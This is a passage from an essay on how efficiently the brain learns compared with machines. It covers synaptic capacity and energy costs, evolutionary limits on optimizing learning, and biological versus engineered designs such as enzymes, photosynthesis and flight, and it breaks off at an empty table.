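Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain does not rely on this kind of averaging, which would make nearly all of its synaptic activity overhead. They point out that a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and that one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. They also see little sign of spare neurons. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point in the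 visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a blind patch.

A neuron can also benefit from averaging without duplicates. It adds up inputs from thousands of synapses that carry different signals, and much of the randomness cancels out. An opinion poll similarly asks 1,000 people once each instead of asking each person many times. Synaptic noise therefore probably wastes much less than one would expect from the failure rate of a single synapse.

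### How many bits a synapse can hold

A synapse's strength closely follows the size of its spine, the small bump on the receiving neuron where most excitatory synapses sit. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer et al., 2015) used this relationship to estimate how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. It examined an electron-microscope reconstruction of rat hippocampus for fibres that had made two or more synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. These synapses had experienced the same activity on both sides, so a perfectly precise learning mechanism would have made them the same size. The heads of the paired spines were nearly identical in size. From the small differences between them, the paper estimated that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to hold 4.7 bits.

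A single spike reveals very little of this. If a synapse releases transmitter for a quarter of the spikes that reach it, measuring its strength to within 10% takes about 300 spikes, or five minutes at one spike a second. A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, puts the capacity lower, at 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine. It gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits for the rat hippocampus and attributes the difference from earlier work to the method of estimation.

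At 4.7 bits each, 1e14 synapses could hold 59 terabytes, about 6,000 times Byrnes's estimate of 10 gigabytes for what an adult brain knows. Part of the gap comes from the difference between storing information and retrieving it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could read every synapse directly, but a brain has to retrieve memories through the firing of neurons. Memories that share synapses can interfere, so a network that filled every synapse might recall very little.

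Synapses also form and disappear. According to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, up to 15% of spines in a rodent's sensory cortex turn over each day, and 5% in its motor cortex. If memories depend on synapses, the brain presumably spreads each one over many of them, so that it survives losing some. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, suggests instead that long-term memories depend on which genes are active in the cell's nucleus. One piece of evidence is that fruit fly larvae trained to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook describes parts of this theory as speculation. If the theory is right, the number of synapses is a poor measure of how much the brain can remember.

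Counting only the strengths of existing synapses could also miss the information stored in the choice of which neurons to connect. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that if each of 1e10 cortical neurons could make or withdraw connections to ten others, this would add 1e11 bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. That is more than Byrnes's whole estimate but tiny compared with 59 terabytes.

### Learning the same thing in many places

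As Byrnes suggests, much of what the brain stores may be copies. Suppose an artificial network detects edges in 11-by-11-pixel squares, using 121 weights. With a separate detector at every position in a 224-by-224-pixel image, it would have to learn about 6 million weights. A convolutional network uses the same 121 weights at every position, so an edge in one corner of a training image improves the detector for the whole image.

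The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has about 10,000 modules called hypercolumns. Each has around 100,000 neurons and detects a full set of features in one small patch of the visual field. A synapse in one module has no known way to copy a weight from another, so each module has to learn separately from experience. If they all end up with the same knowledge, a program could store it once and cut the storage needed by a factor of up to 10,000. The program would still have to apply the feature detectors to every patch, so it would do the same amount of arithmetic.

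The saving in data is probably much smaller for edges, since every patch of the visual field receives many of them each day. It could be larger for rarer things, but people partly get around the problem by looking straight at each new word or face, which sends it to the same central part of the visual system.

Genes provide another way to share. Zheng and Meister note that the retina's millions of neurons come in only about 100 types, and that the connections between them depend on type. A change to one gene can therefore rewire thousands of places at once. They also think each patch of the visual cortex has little left to learn. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw only edges with orientations in a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180. By their calculation, learning this took only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

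That calculation covers how often edges of each orientation appear, but leaves out most of what an image classifier learns, such as how edges combine into wheels and faces. Genes also can't share what an animal learned last week. The lack of weight sharing probably puts the brain at some disadvantage, but a much smaller one for simple features that evolution could build in than for things each person has to learn.

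### The price of a memory

Changing synapses takes energy as well as space. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (van Rossum and Pache, 2024) describes an experiment in which fruit flies were starved after forming long-term memories. Forming the memories shortened their lives by 20%. Starving flies normally stop forming such memories, and those that researchers forced to form them died sooner.

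Van Rossum and colleagues had earlier estimated from work on flies that learning takes 10 millijoules per bit. *Brain activity and cognition* gives a figure of about 5e-14 joules for processing one bit of visual information in a blowfly, so learning a bit would take about 200 billion times as much energy as seeing one. The chip figures in the previous section imply that fetching a bit from computer memory also takes far less energy, about 2e-11 joules. But that comparison understates the energy a computer needs to learn, because training rewrites the same weights many times, while the fly estimate is for a bit that the animal has finished learning. Nobody knows which process in the fly uses most of the energy.

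If people used as much energy per bit learned as flies do, learning 10 gigabytes would take 8e8 joules, or about 4% of the energy a brain uses in 32 years. Storing 4.7 bits in every synapse would take more than 200 times the energy the brain uses in that time. Human neurons may well learn more efficiently than a fly's, but they would have to be hundreds of times more efficient for anyone to fill all their synapses.

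Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, used a fluorescent sensor inside neurons to track their glucose while mice learned. Mice took more than a minute to find water in a maze at first, but less than 20 seconds after one to three runs. Neurons in the hippocampus used glucose fastest on the first run and much more slowly on later ones. When the researchers blocked the familiar route, glucose use rose again, although overall neural activity did not change significantly.

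The motor cortex of mice learning to grasp pellets showed a similar pattern. The glucose used per successful reach fell over four days of practice. A drug that blocks the production of new proteins delayed learning and kept glucose use high. These results suggest that learning itself uses energy, and that practice later reduces the energy the task requires. They can't confirm the estimate of 10 millijoules, because the sensor measures relative changes in glucose rather than joules and doesn't separate the energy used for rewiring from the energy used to run the maze.

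### Learning by changing fewer synapses

Standard training changes every connection in an artificial network after every example or batch of examples. Van Rossum and Pache tried rules that use less energy on a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. One rule calculated all the changes but made only the largest, about 1% of those in the network's main layer. Accuracy barely fell, and learning was only slightly slower. They saved more energy by confining changes to a small set of neurons, so that a neuron's outgoing connections could change only if its incoming ones could.

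A network can also save energy by waiting to make changes permanent. Successive examples often push a weight up and then down again, so making every change permanent wastes energy. Brains have both temporary changes in synaptic strength, which use little energy, and lasting ones, which use more. In the simulations, the network accumulated temporary changes and made them permanent only when their total was large enough.

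These rules save energy, but some of them remove an advantage of large networks. When van Rossum and Pache let every connection change, a network with 100 times as many neurons in its middle layer needed about a third as many examples, but made about 30 times as many changes in total. When they allowed only a fixed subset of connections to change, the larger network no longer learned faster. A brain that has to save energy may therefore need more experience than a machine that can change all its connections. The factor of three comes from a small network learning a simple task, and it could be very different for a brain.

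### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister calculate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options every second. A fast typist enters 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to memorize which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, which is 65 bits of information. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. The record for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to 18 bits a second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second.

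Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, for a total of about 5, which is close to Byrnes's estimate. On this view, the brain has so much more storage than it needs that it can use it very inefficiently.

Critics object that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does. In a reply reported by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's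 cube. The measure counts the choice of turn but ignores the grip, finger movements and corrections by touch needed to make it.

The same objection weakens the estimate of memory. By the age of four, a child has taken in about 1e15 bytes through the eyes, according to a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that Xie and Alanwar cite. If the brain kept one part in 100,000 of that, it would already have stored 10 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has convincingly proposed how so much unconscious information would shape the brain's wiring.

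Even if 10 bits a second is right, it doesn't show that the brain is wasteful. A program that checks whether a huge number is prime may do billions of operations to produce a single bit, and all of them may be necessary. It is harder to explain why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister mention a realistic model of a simple decision-making circuit that needs just 2,000 neurons, so the cortex has room for a great many such circuits. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer one body towards food, and that human thought inherited the limit of doing one thing at a time. A machine could follow thousands of lessons at once, which would let it learn in less time but wouldn't reduce the number of lessons it needed.

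### What noise and spare parts may be good for

Some of this apparent waste may help the brain learn. A learner that always does what has worked best so far can get stuck, as AIXI does with a bad reference machine. Random variation makes the learner try something else. Noise can also prevent overfitting, which is learning the quirks of particular examples instead of the general pattern. Engineers add noise for this reason, as in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

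Noise might also represent uncertainty. If an animal in the distance is probably a dog but could be a wolf, a noisy network might settle on "dog" 70% of the time and "wolf" 30%, so that its changing answers reflect the odds. This could be useful because exact probabilities are often too hard to calculate. But the brain could also approximate them without noise. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) defends a theory in which the brain stores approximate probabilities and adjusts them to reduce its prediction errors.

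A computer can produce randomness when an algorithm needs it and turn it off afterwards. Each random number takes several operations to generate, which adds up at the brain's rate of 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic events a second, whereas unreliable synapses supply randomness without extra operations. But a designer could add noise only where it helps, and the amount that cells happen to produce probably isn't the best for every task.

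The case for spare synapses is stronger, because larger networks learned from fewer examples in van Rossum and Pache's simulations. This fits Byrnes's idea that learning needs spare capacity. Some of the gap between 59 terabytes and 10 gigabytes may therefore be working space, and a machine that lacked this space while it was still learning might need more data.

The complicated shape of neurons may also save more resources than it uses. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, and each branch can combine its own inputs before passing a result to the cell body. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* tested this in an image classifier by replacing its simple units with branched ones while keeping the number of parameters the same. The branched network performed about as well with as few as a quarter of the neurons, so it sent far fewer signals between layers.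 In a brain, fewer neurons would mean fewer long fibres to build and power. The branches did not give the network any extra capacity to learn, so this saving is a good reason for brains to have them, but it isn't evidence of a better learning algorithm.

### Material or algorithm

A chip running the brain's exact learning algorithm would have no vesicle failures unless the program imitated them, and it would not need pumps or protein production. It would also not need the energy that synapses use to hold their weights steady while their molecules fluctuate, which *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* analyses. Avoiding these features of the biological material could save a lot of energy, and perhaps many operations, but the chip would need just as much data as the brain because the algorithm would be the same.

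Other overheads probably began as ways of coping with the material, but they would remain in the copy unless the algorithm were changed. The copy would still learn the same feature separately in thousands of places, and if the brain saves energy by changing few synapses, the copy would also change few. Weight sharing is the clearest opportunity for improvement, because engineers already use it and it saves both data and memory. Changing more synapses at once might also help, but it could make new learning overwrite old learning, which changing few synapses may help the brain avoid.

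## How well evolution could have optimized learning

Natural selection produced the brain's compromises, such as changing few synapses to save energy. The better natural selection is at finding designs, the less likely it is that much better compromises exist. Its search starts from existing designs. Mutations change these at random, and the changes whose carriers leave more offspring become more common.

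### Small steps that each have to pay

Animals have to survive and breed at every stage of their evolution, whereas an engineer can leave a machine broken until its redesign is finished. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of an innovation that takes 40 bits of new design, such as an organ for sensing electric fields. The chance that one animal gets all 40 bits right by luck is 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. But the innovation could arrive in ten stages of 4 bits, each bringing 2% more offspring. One animal in 16 would have each new stage by chance, and the descendants of these animals would make up half the population after about 130 generations. All ten stages would take about 1,300 generations. If the early stages brought no benefit, however, selection would not favour them.

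Evolution can stop at a local optimum, a design that beats its near neighbours but isn't the best possible. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes this in a standard model of a genome of 5 million letters that starts out random. If each letter affects survival independently, selection changes about three-quarters of the letters and always reaches the best genome. If every letter's effect depends on all the others, the search stops after about 17 helpful mutations. Any single change would then do harm, although nearly all of the genome is still random. Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes. So the fact that most mutations affecting the brain are harmful doesn't show that its design is close to the best.

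Genes also tend to affect several traits at once, so natural selection could still remove a mutation that improved learning if it harmed something else. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* describes a comparison in which genes active in the brain had changed fastest in mice and slowest in humans. The biologist Chung-I Wu suggests that proteins in the human brain interact with so many others that most changes disrupt something.

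Evolution probably could not have made some improvements, because brains have to grow from a single cell and consist of cells that feed and repair themselves. Nobody knows of a series of small, useful mutations that would turn a nerve fibre into a copper wire or let a synapse copy its strength to 10,000 others. Adjusting an existing learning rule is much easier, because the size and duration of a synaptic change depend on the amounts of various proteins, which mutations can raise or lower. Selection has probably tuned the brain's learning rule quite well, but very different kinds of rule may never have arisen.

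### One score per lifetime

Natural selection is also based on very little information about what an animal did right. Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) formalizes this by modeling evolution as a restricted form of learning. In the model, a genome encodes a rule for how to behave in each situation. Each generation contains a limited number of slightly different rules, and a rule survives if it scores well enough on average over a limited number of situations. A task is evolvable if this process gets close to the best rule in a number of generations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Valiant proved that the evolvable tasks are some, but not all, of the learnable ones.

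The noiseless puzzle of the 1,000 switches and the lamp shows why. A learner that examines individual examples can solve it easily. Suppose instead that each genome encodes a guess about which switches matter, and its score is how often it predicts the lamp correctly. Every incorrect set of switches scores 50%, even one that is wrong about a single switch. Getting closer to the correct set doesn't improve the score until the guess is exactly right, so selection can't do better than trying sets at random, which would take far too long.

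Brains partly get around this restriction, because an animal can learn from a single bad meal. But the learning algorithm that makes this possible came from evolution, which is slower and had only reproductive success to work with. Evolution would almost never reach an algorithm whose parts are useless separately, even if it were far better than the brain's. Valiant's theory shows that some problems have solutions like this, but not that learning is one of those problems.

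### How many bits selection can add

Suppose a trait comes in k equally common variants and only animals with the best one survive. Picking one variant out of k takes log₂ k bits. So if one in k offspring survives to breed, selection can add at most about log₂ k bits a generation. In Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a couple has 16 children, of whom two survive. One in eight survives, so the limit is 3 bits a generation. Worden proposed the same kind of limit in 1995, which allows 1 bit with four children per couple.

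The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, which is 300,000 generations of 20 years:

4 children per couple: 300,000 × 1 bit = 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes

16 children per couple: 300,000 × 3 bits = 900,000 bits, or about 112 kilobytes

Both totals are tiny compared with the genome's 700 megabytes, and they cover every trait that selection was changing, including feet, teeth and immune systems. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to the brain, as Worden supposes for illustration, the brain's share would be about 4 kilobytes, roughly a page of text.

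Older estimates were lower still. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 that replacing one gene variant with another typically requires about 30 times as many deaths as there are individuals in a generation. He thought a species could sustain one replacement every 300 generations, which allows 1,000 replacements since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. If each new variant started as one copy among 20,000, its spread added at most about 14 bits, because 20,000 is roughly 2^14. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) showed that the information gained is proportional to Haldane's ratio of deaths to population size. Kimura's standard rate works out at about 0.29 bits a generation.

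The physicist David MacKay argued that sex makes evolution much faster. In his model, the genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Mixing two parents' genes produces children whose fitness differs by about √G, so keeping the better half raises the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 1e8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits a generation. Worden objects that fitness isn't a simple sum, because one failed enzyme stops a whole chain of reactions, however good the other enzymes are.

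This is a good objection to MacKay's figure, but Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that is also far above Worden's and does not require fitness to be a sum. For a sexual population of N individuals, it is:

bits per generation ≤ 2 × N × C

C measures how much fitness varies within the population. If N is 10,000 and C is a modest 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation.

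The older limits lack the factor of N because they assume strong selection. If only carriers of one new mutation can breed, selecting all the parents in the population establishes just that one mutation. Weak selection on thousands of sites slightly shifts the odds of which variant each site carries, and the shifts add up. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 sites held less than a tenth of a bit each, for a total of 88 bits, with very little variation in fitness.

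| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | About 0.05 | 14,000 |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 86,000 |
| Worden, 4 children per couple | At most 1 | 300,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues | At most 600 | 180 million |
| MacKay | About 10,000 at first | Up to 100 million, the model's whole genome |

Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have sustained 600 bits a generation, because some selection was strong and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains. But many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so Worden's limit is too strict to be a general law. Yudkowsky reported in an addendum to his essay that simulations with sexual reproduction suggested selection could maintain far more information than he had argued.

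These figures measure how much selection has shaped a genome, not how good the result is. Even Worden's page of text is long enough for a program that trains a small neural network. If the rate was slow, our ancestors could not have evolved a large store of new inherited knowledge since the split, but their learning algorithm could still have changed.

### The drift barrier

In a small population, a helpful mutation can disappear because its few carriers happen to leave no children. According to *GTDrift*, chance dominates when a mutation's effect on the number of offspring, multiplied by the effective population size (N), is less than 1. N is the size of an idealized population equally affected by chance, and for our ancestors it was around 10,000. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that a species stops improving once the remaining improvements are too small for selection to favour. This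 limit, called the drift barrier, is usually put at about 1/(2N).

Suppose a mutation saved 1% of the brain's energy, or 0.2 watts. A resting body uses about 100 watts, so this would save 0.2% of the body's energy, or about 4 kilocalories a day. If the number of surviving children rose in proportion:

advantage = 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002

drift barrier = 1 ÷ (2 × 10,000) = 0.00005

The advantage is 40 times the barrier, so selection could favour the mutation even if most of the saved energy made no difference to reproduction.

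Such a mutation would still usually be lost by chance. A new mutation with a small advantage s spreads through the whole population with a probability of about 2s, which here is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. A particular one-letter mutation occurs about once in 80 million copies of the genome, which in a population with 20,000 copies means once every 4,000 generations. The average wait for one that spreads would therefore be about a million generations, more than three times as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate. If 100 different mutations could each save the same energy, the wait would fall to about 10,000 generations. For improvements of this size, the supply of mutations probably limited our recent ancestors more than drift did.

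Drift could matter more for learning, depending on how much learning efficiency affects reproduction. It takes about 230 improvements of 1% each to make a learner ten times as efficient. If each one raised the number of surviving children by less than 0.005%, selection could not reliably favour any of them, and the tenfold gain would not evolve. But then learning ten times as efficiently would bring at most about 1% more surviving children. Such a small benefit is hard to believe for a species that depends on learning as much as humans do, although it may be true of some short-lived animals.

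The strongest evidence for the drift barrier comes from comparisons between very different organisms. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* reports that mutation rates are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, as Lynch's theory predicts. It is less clear whether the theory explains differences among mammals. Lynch also proposed that species with small populations accumulate useless DNA, but *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* reports no reliable link between population size and genome size after allowing for shared ancestry.

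### Half a billion years of nervous systems

The brain's older parts had much longer to improve than the features that distinguish humans from apes. Worden points out that trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and that these would have been useless without a brain to process what they saw. He estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since then. Even at a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added 10 million bits to the design of the brain, over 300 times as much as it could have added since the human lineage split from chimpanzees.

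Many of these early populations were also probably much larger than ours. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* lists effective population sizes of about 10 million to 280 million for single-celled species, which makes their drift barrier 1,000 to 28,000 times lower than it was for our ancestors. Neurons inherited much of their basic machinery, including many ion channels, from single-celled ancestors, so selection has probably refined that machinery extremely well. The machinery may have become slightly worse since then. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* explains that large animals have smaller effective populations and may therefore carry more slightly harmful mutations.

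Similar abilities have also evolved in distant relatives. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved good memories and can use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can also use tools. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

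Cannell reads this as a sign that the brain's learning algorithm is near-optimal. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that evolution arrived several times at the same solution, a neural network that approximates Bayes' rule, and that AI researchers then worked out much of it for themselves. He thinks at least one of these searches would probably have found a dramatically better method if one existed.

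This is good evidence that the method works well and is easy to reach by small steps. It is weaker evidence that nothing better exists, because several searches can end at the same local optimum if it is the easiest to reach. The searches also weren't fully independent, since octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, and the inventors of artificial neural networks took the idea from brains. Cannell's description also covers many methods. For example, two networks could both approximate Bayes' rule even if one needed 1,000 times as much data as the other.

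### What our own existence can show

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of human intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is fairly easy to find. Minds like ours might develop on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people will exist, each in a numbered room. Heads creates ten people and tails creates 1,000. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because tails would put only 1% of people in the first ten rooms. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat possibilities with more people as more likely to begin with.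 This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption gives a factor of about 10^1000 in favour of intelligence being easy to evolve, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is not evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we have to rely on other evidence. Clever octopuses count as such evidence because we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever.

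The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many unlikely steps intelligence required. If people have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we look only at those who succeed, then locks that would normally take one hour, ten hours or a million years all take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end. If evolution had needed many unlikely steps, intelligence would therefore probably have appeared just before the Earth became uninhabitable. It seems to have appeared about a billion years earlier than that, which suggests there were only a few such steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred since the split from chimpanzees.

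This bears on how hard human-level intelligence is to find, but it doesn't settle how much better a mind could be. The first species able to build a civilization would ask these questions whether its brain was near the limit or far below it.

### From chimpanzees to people

We may learn more about what lies above the human level by comparing humans with chimpanzees. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) reports that the two species' genomes are 99% similar. Researchers at the university studied the parts of human DNA that have changed fastest since the species split, at about ten times the rate expected for mammals. They found that these parts affect how neurons develop. Since the split, humans but not chimpanzees have learned to do mathematics and fly to the Moon.

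If the few genetic changes between apes and humans greatly improved the learning algorithm, then the apes' algorithm was still far from optimal after more than 500 million years of evolution. Ours might also be far from optimal, because evolution has had little time to improve it further. But humans' greater ability could instead have come from bigger brains, or from language and culture.

Cannell thinks the change was mostly in scale. He estimates that human brains get about ten times as much training computation as other apes' brains, with a factor of three from their size, another three from a longer childhood, and a little from other adjustments. He argues that this was enough for language, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Worden also thinks the human brain has more circuits than other primates' brains but very few new kinds. Making a brain grow for longer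 could take only a few mutations, so this explanation requires much less information than even the lowest estimate of what selection added.

Culture must explain much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. People living 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing or mathematics. Culture can't explain everything, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs but never a full human language. They may lack a large enough brain, the right inherited priors or a good enough learning algorithm. The small genetic difference between the species doesn't show which, because a change to a learning rule could also take only a few mutations.

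Even if only scale mattered, machines could become much more capable than humans. Childbirth and the food families could provide limited how large human brains evolved to be, and neither limits a machine. But a larger copy of the same brain would be evidence of a better learning algorithm only if it learned more from the same data than its extra size could explain.

### A bad search or a different goal

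Evolution could have left much room for better learning algorithms in two ways. It may have optimized learning poorly, in which case a better learner could have beaten our ancestors even at finding food, raising children and getting along with others. Or it may have optimized learning well, but for something other than scientific ability.

The evidence that evolution searched poorly for learning algorithms is mixed. Evolution is confined to small steps and living cells, which could have kept it from finding a much better algorithm, but it had a very long time to improve the old parts of the brain. Genetic drift probably caused only small losses in learning ability, unless learning added surprisingly little to fitness. Large improvements over the brain would therefore more plausibly come from a very different kind of algorithm than from better tuning of the one we have.

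The evidence that evolution selected for something other than scientific ability is much stronger. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, or 250 generations of 20 years, and for most of that time very few of them did anything like science. At Worden's 1 bit per generation, selection could have added at most 250 bits, even if it had favoured nothing but scientific ability. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that greater intelligence can require a longer childhood, and that better learning is less useful to animals that are likely to die young.

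Evolution selected for goals other than science, but that doesn't necessarily make the brain's learning algorithm worse. An algorithm that learns efficiently from experience could be about as useful for studying physics as for tracking animals. Inherited priors are less adaptable. For example, children learn who is angry with whom more easily than they learn long division, although long division is much simpler for a machine. If the brain is limited at science mainly because evolution selected for other goals, much of the room for improvement may lie in better priors and in what the learner spends its time on.

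## Biological and engineered designs compared

Evolution has also produced solutions to problems in chemistry, optics and flight, and physicists can calculate how good a solution to some of these problems could be. The closer most biological designs come to such limits, the more likely it is that the brain's learning algorithm is near its own limit.

### Close to a physical limit

ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier, ATP, works much like a turbine. Hydrogen ions flow through it and turn a rotor, which presses the ingredients of ATP together. The enzyme may be nearly 100% efficient, compared with about 95% for a large electric motor. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old and a bottleneck for all of metabolism.

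The rod cells that people use to see in dim light can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so no detector could sense a fainter signal. The best laboratory detectors also respond to single photons and miss fewer than one in ten, but they work only at a few degrees above absolute zero. The eye works at body temperature, but it loses most of the photons that enter it before any rod responds, so it detects a much smaller share of the light than is physically possible.

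Enzymes speed up chemical reactions, but they can't work faster than diffusion brings them the molecules they act on. When those molecules are scarce, chemists measure an enzyme's speed as a rate per unit of concentration. Diffusion caps this rate at a value between about 1e8 and 1e10 per molar per second, depending on the molecules. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, triose phosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps break down sugar, works almost at this limit.

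Cannell thinks cells in general use close to the minimum energy, and gives DNA copying as an example. A cell uses about four ATP molecules to copy one base pair. Copying a pair means choosing two new letters from an alphabet of four, which is 4 bits, so the cell uses about one ATP per bit. This is about 27 times the Landauer limit, a small factor for a process that also has to be fast and accurate.

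### Far from a physical limit

Triose phosphate isomerase, a common textbook example, is not typical of enzymes. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, analysed measurements of several thousand enzymes. The average one had a catalytic efficiency of about 10⁵ M⁻¹s⁻¹, at least 1,000 times below the diffusion limit. With plenty of raw material, it completed about 10 reactions a second.

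Weak selection probably explains much of this. Once an enzyme is no longer the slowest step in its pathway, making it faster barely changes the output. Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes substances a cell can often live without, are about 30 times slower on average than those in central metabolism. But a cell has to make more copies of a slow enzyme, and *Optimal enzyme profiles in unbranched metabolic pathways* points out that protein takes up much of a cell's energy and space, so a cell should save it wherever it can. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* calls the slowness of enzymes an unresolved paradox and reports signs that many of them are still getting faster.

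Enzymes much better than the known ones probably exist. A protein of 300 amino acids has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390, and evolution and engineers can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. In *How far can you go?*, Kell and Roberts (2026) expect some of the untried sequences to be far better than any known enzyme, although the chance of finding one falls exponentially as the target performance rises. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum before reaching one.

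Photosynthesis is near its limit at one stage but far from it overall. In dim light, almost every photon that a leaf's pigments absorb moves an electron. But the pigments can't use about half of the energy in sunlight, in bright sun leaves release much of what they absorb as heat, and the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes binds oxygen instead. In 2011 Robert Blankenship and colleagues compared crops with solar panels whose electricity is used to make hydrogen from water, so that both stored energy as fuel. Over a year, crops typically stored no more than about 1% of the energy in sunlight, and the panels stored about 10%.

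The largest gap is in signal speed. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while a copper cable carries them at about 200 million, two-thirds of the speed of light. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, so the elephant has to move more slowly and rely less on reflexes. Yet nerve fibres may already be at or near their physical limit, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, because ion channels that opened by chance in a much thinner fibre could set off false spikes.

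### Flight

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. One measure was mass times distance moved per unit of energy. The wandering albatross scored highest, at 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, and the best machine, the Boeing 747-400, reached 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross was about two to eight times as efficient as the 747. The monarch butterfly, at 0.065 to 0.36, scored lower than several of the machines.

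The other measure was distance per unit of energy, regardless of weight. The butterfly outperformed the best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. *flights of wonder*, a post about the project, says a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. But most of the butterfly's advantage comes from its small size. AI Impacts' figures imply that the model plane weighed about 6,000 times as much as the butterfly and was more than half as efficient per kilogram.

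A simple formula explains why the results that allow for weight are so close together. In steady, level flight:

mass × distance ÷ energy = engine efficiency × glide ratio ÷ 9.8

An aircraft's glide ratio is the number of metres it glides forwards for each metre it drops. A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and engines that are about 35% efficient, so it can move about 0.6 kg one metre per joule of fuel. An albatross has a glide ratio of about 20, but its muscles turn only about a fifth of their fuel into work, so it can move about 0.4 kg. Most of the bird's advantage therefore probably comes from soaring on the wind. Neither glide ratio is a fixed limit, since the best gliders have ratios above 60.

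On speed and load, the machines win easily.

| Case | Measure | Biology | Engineering | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
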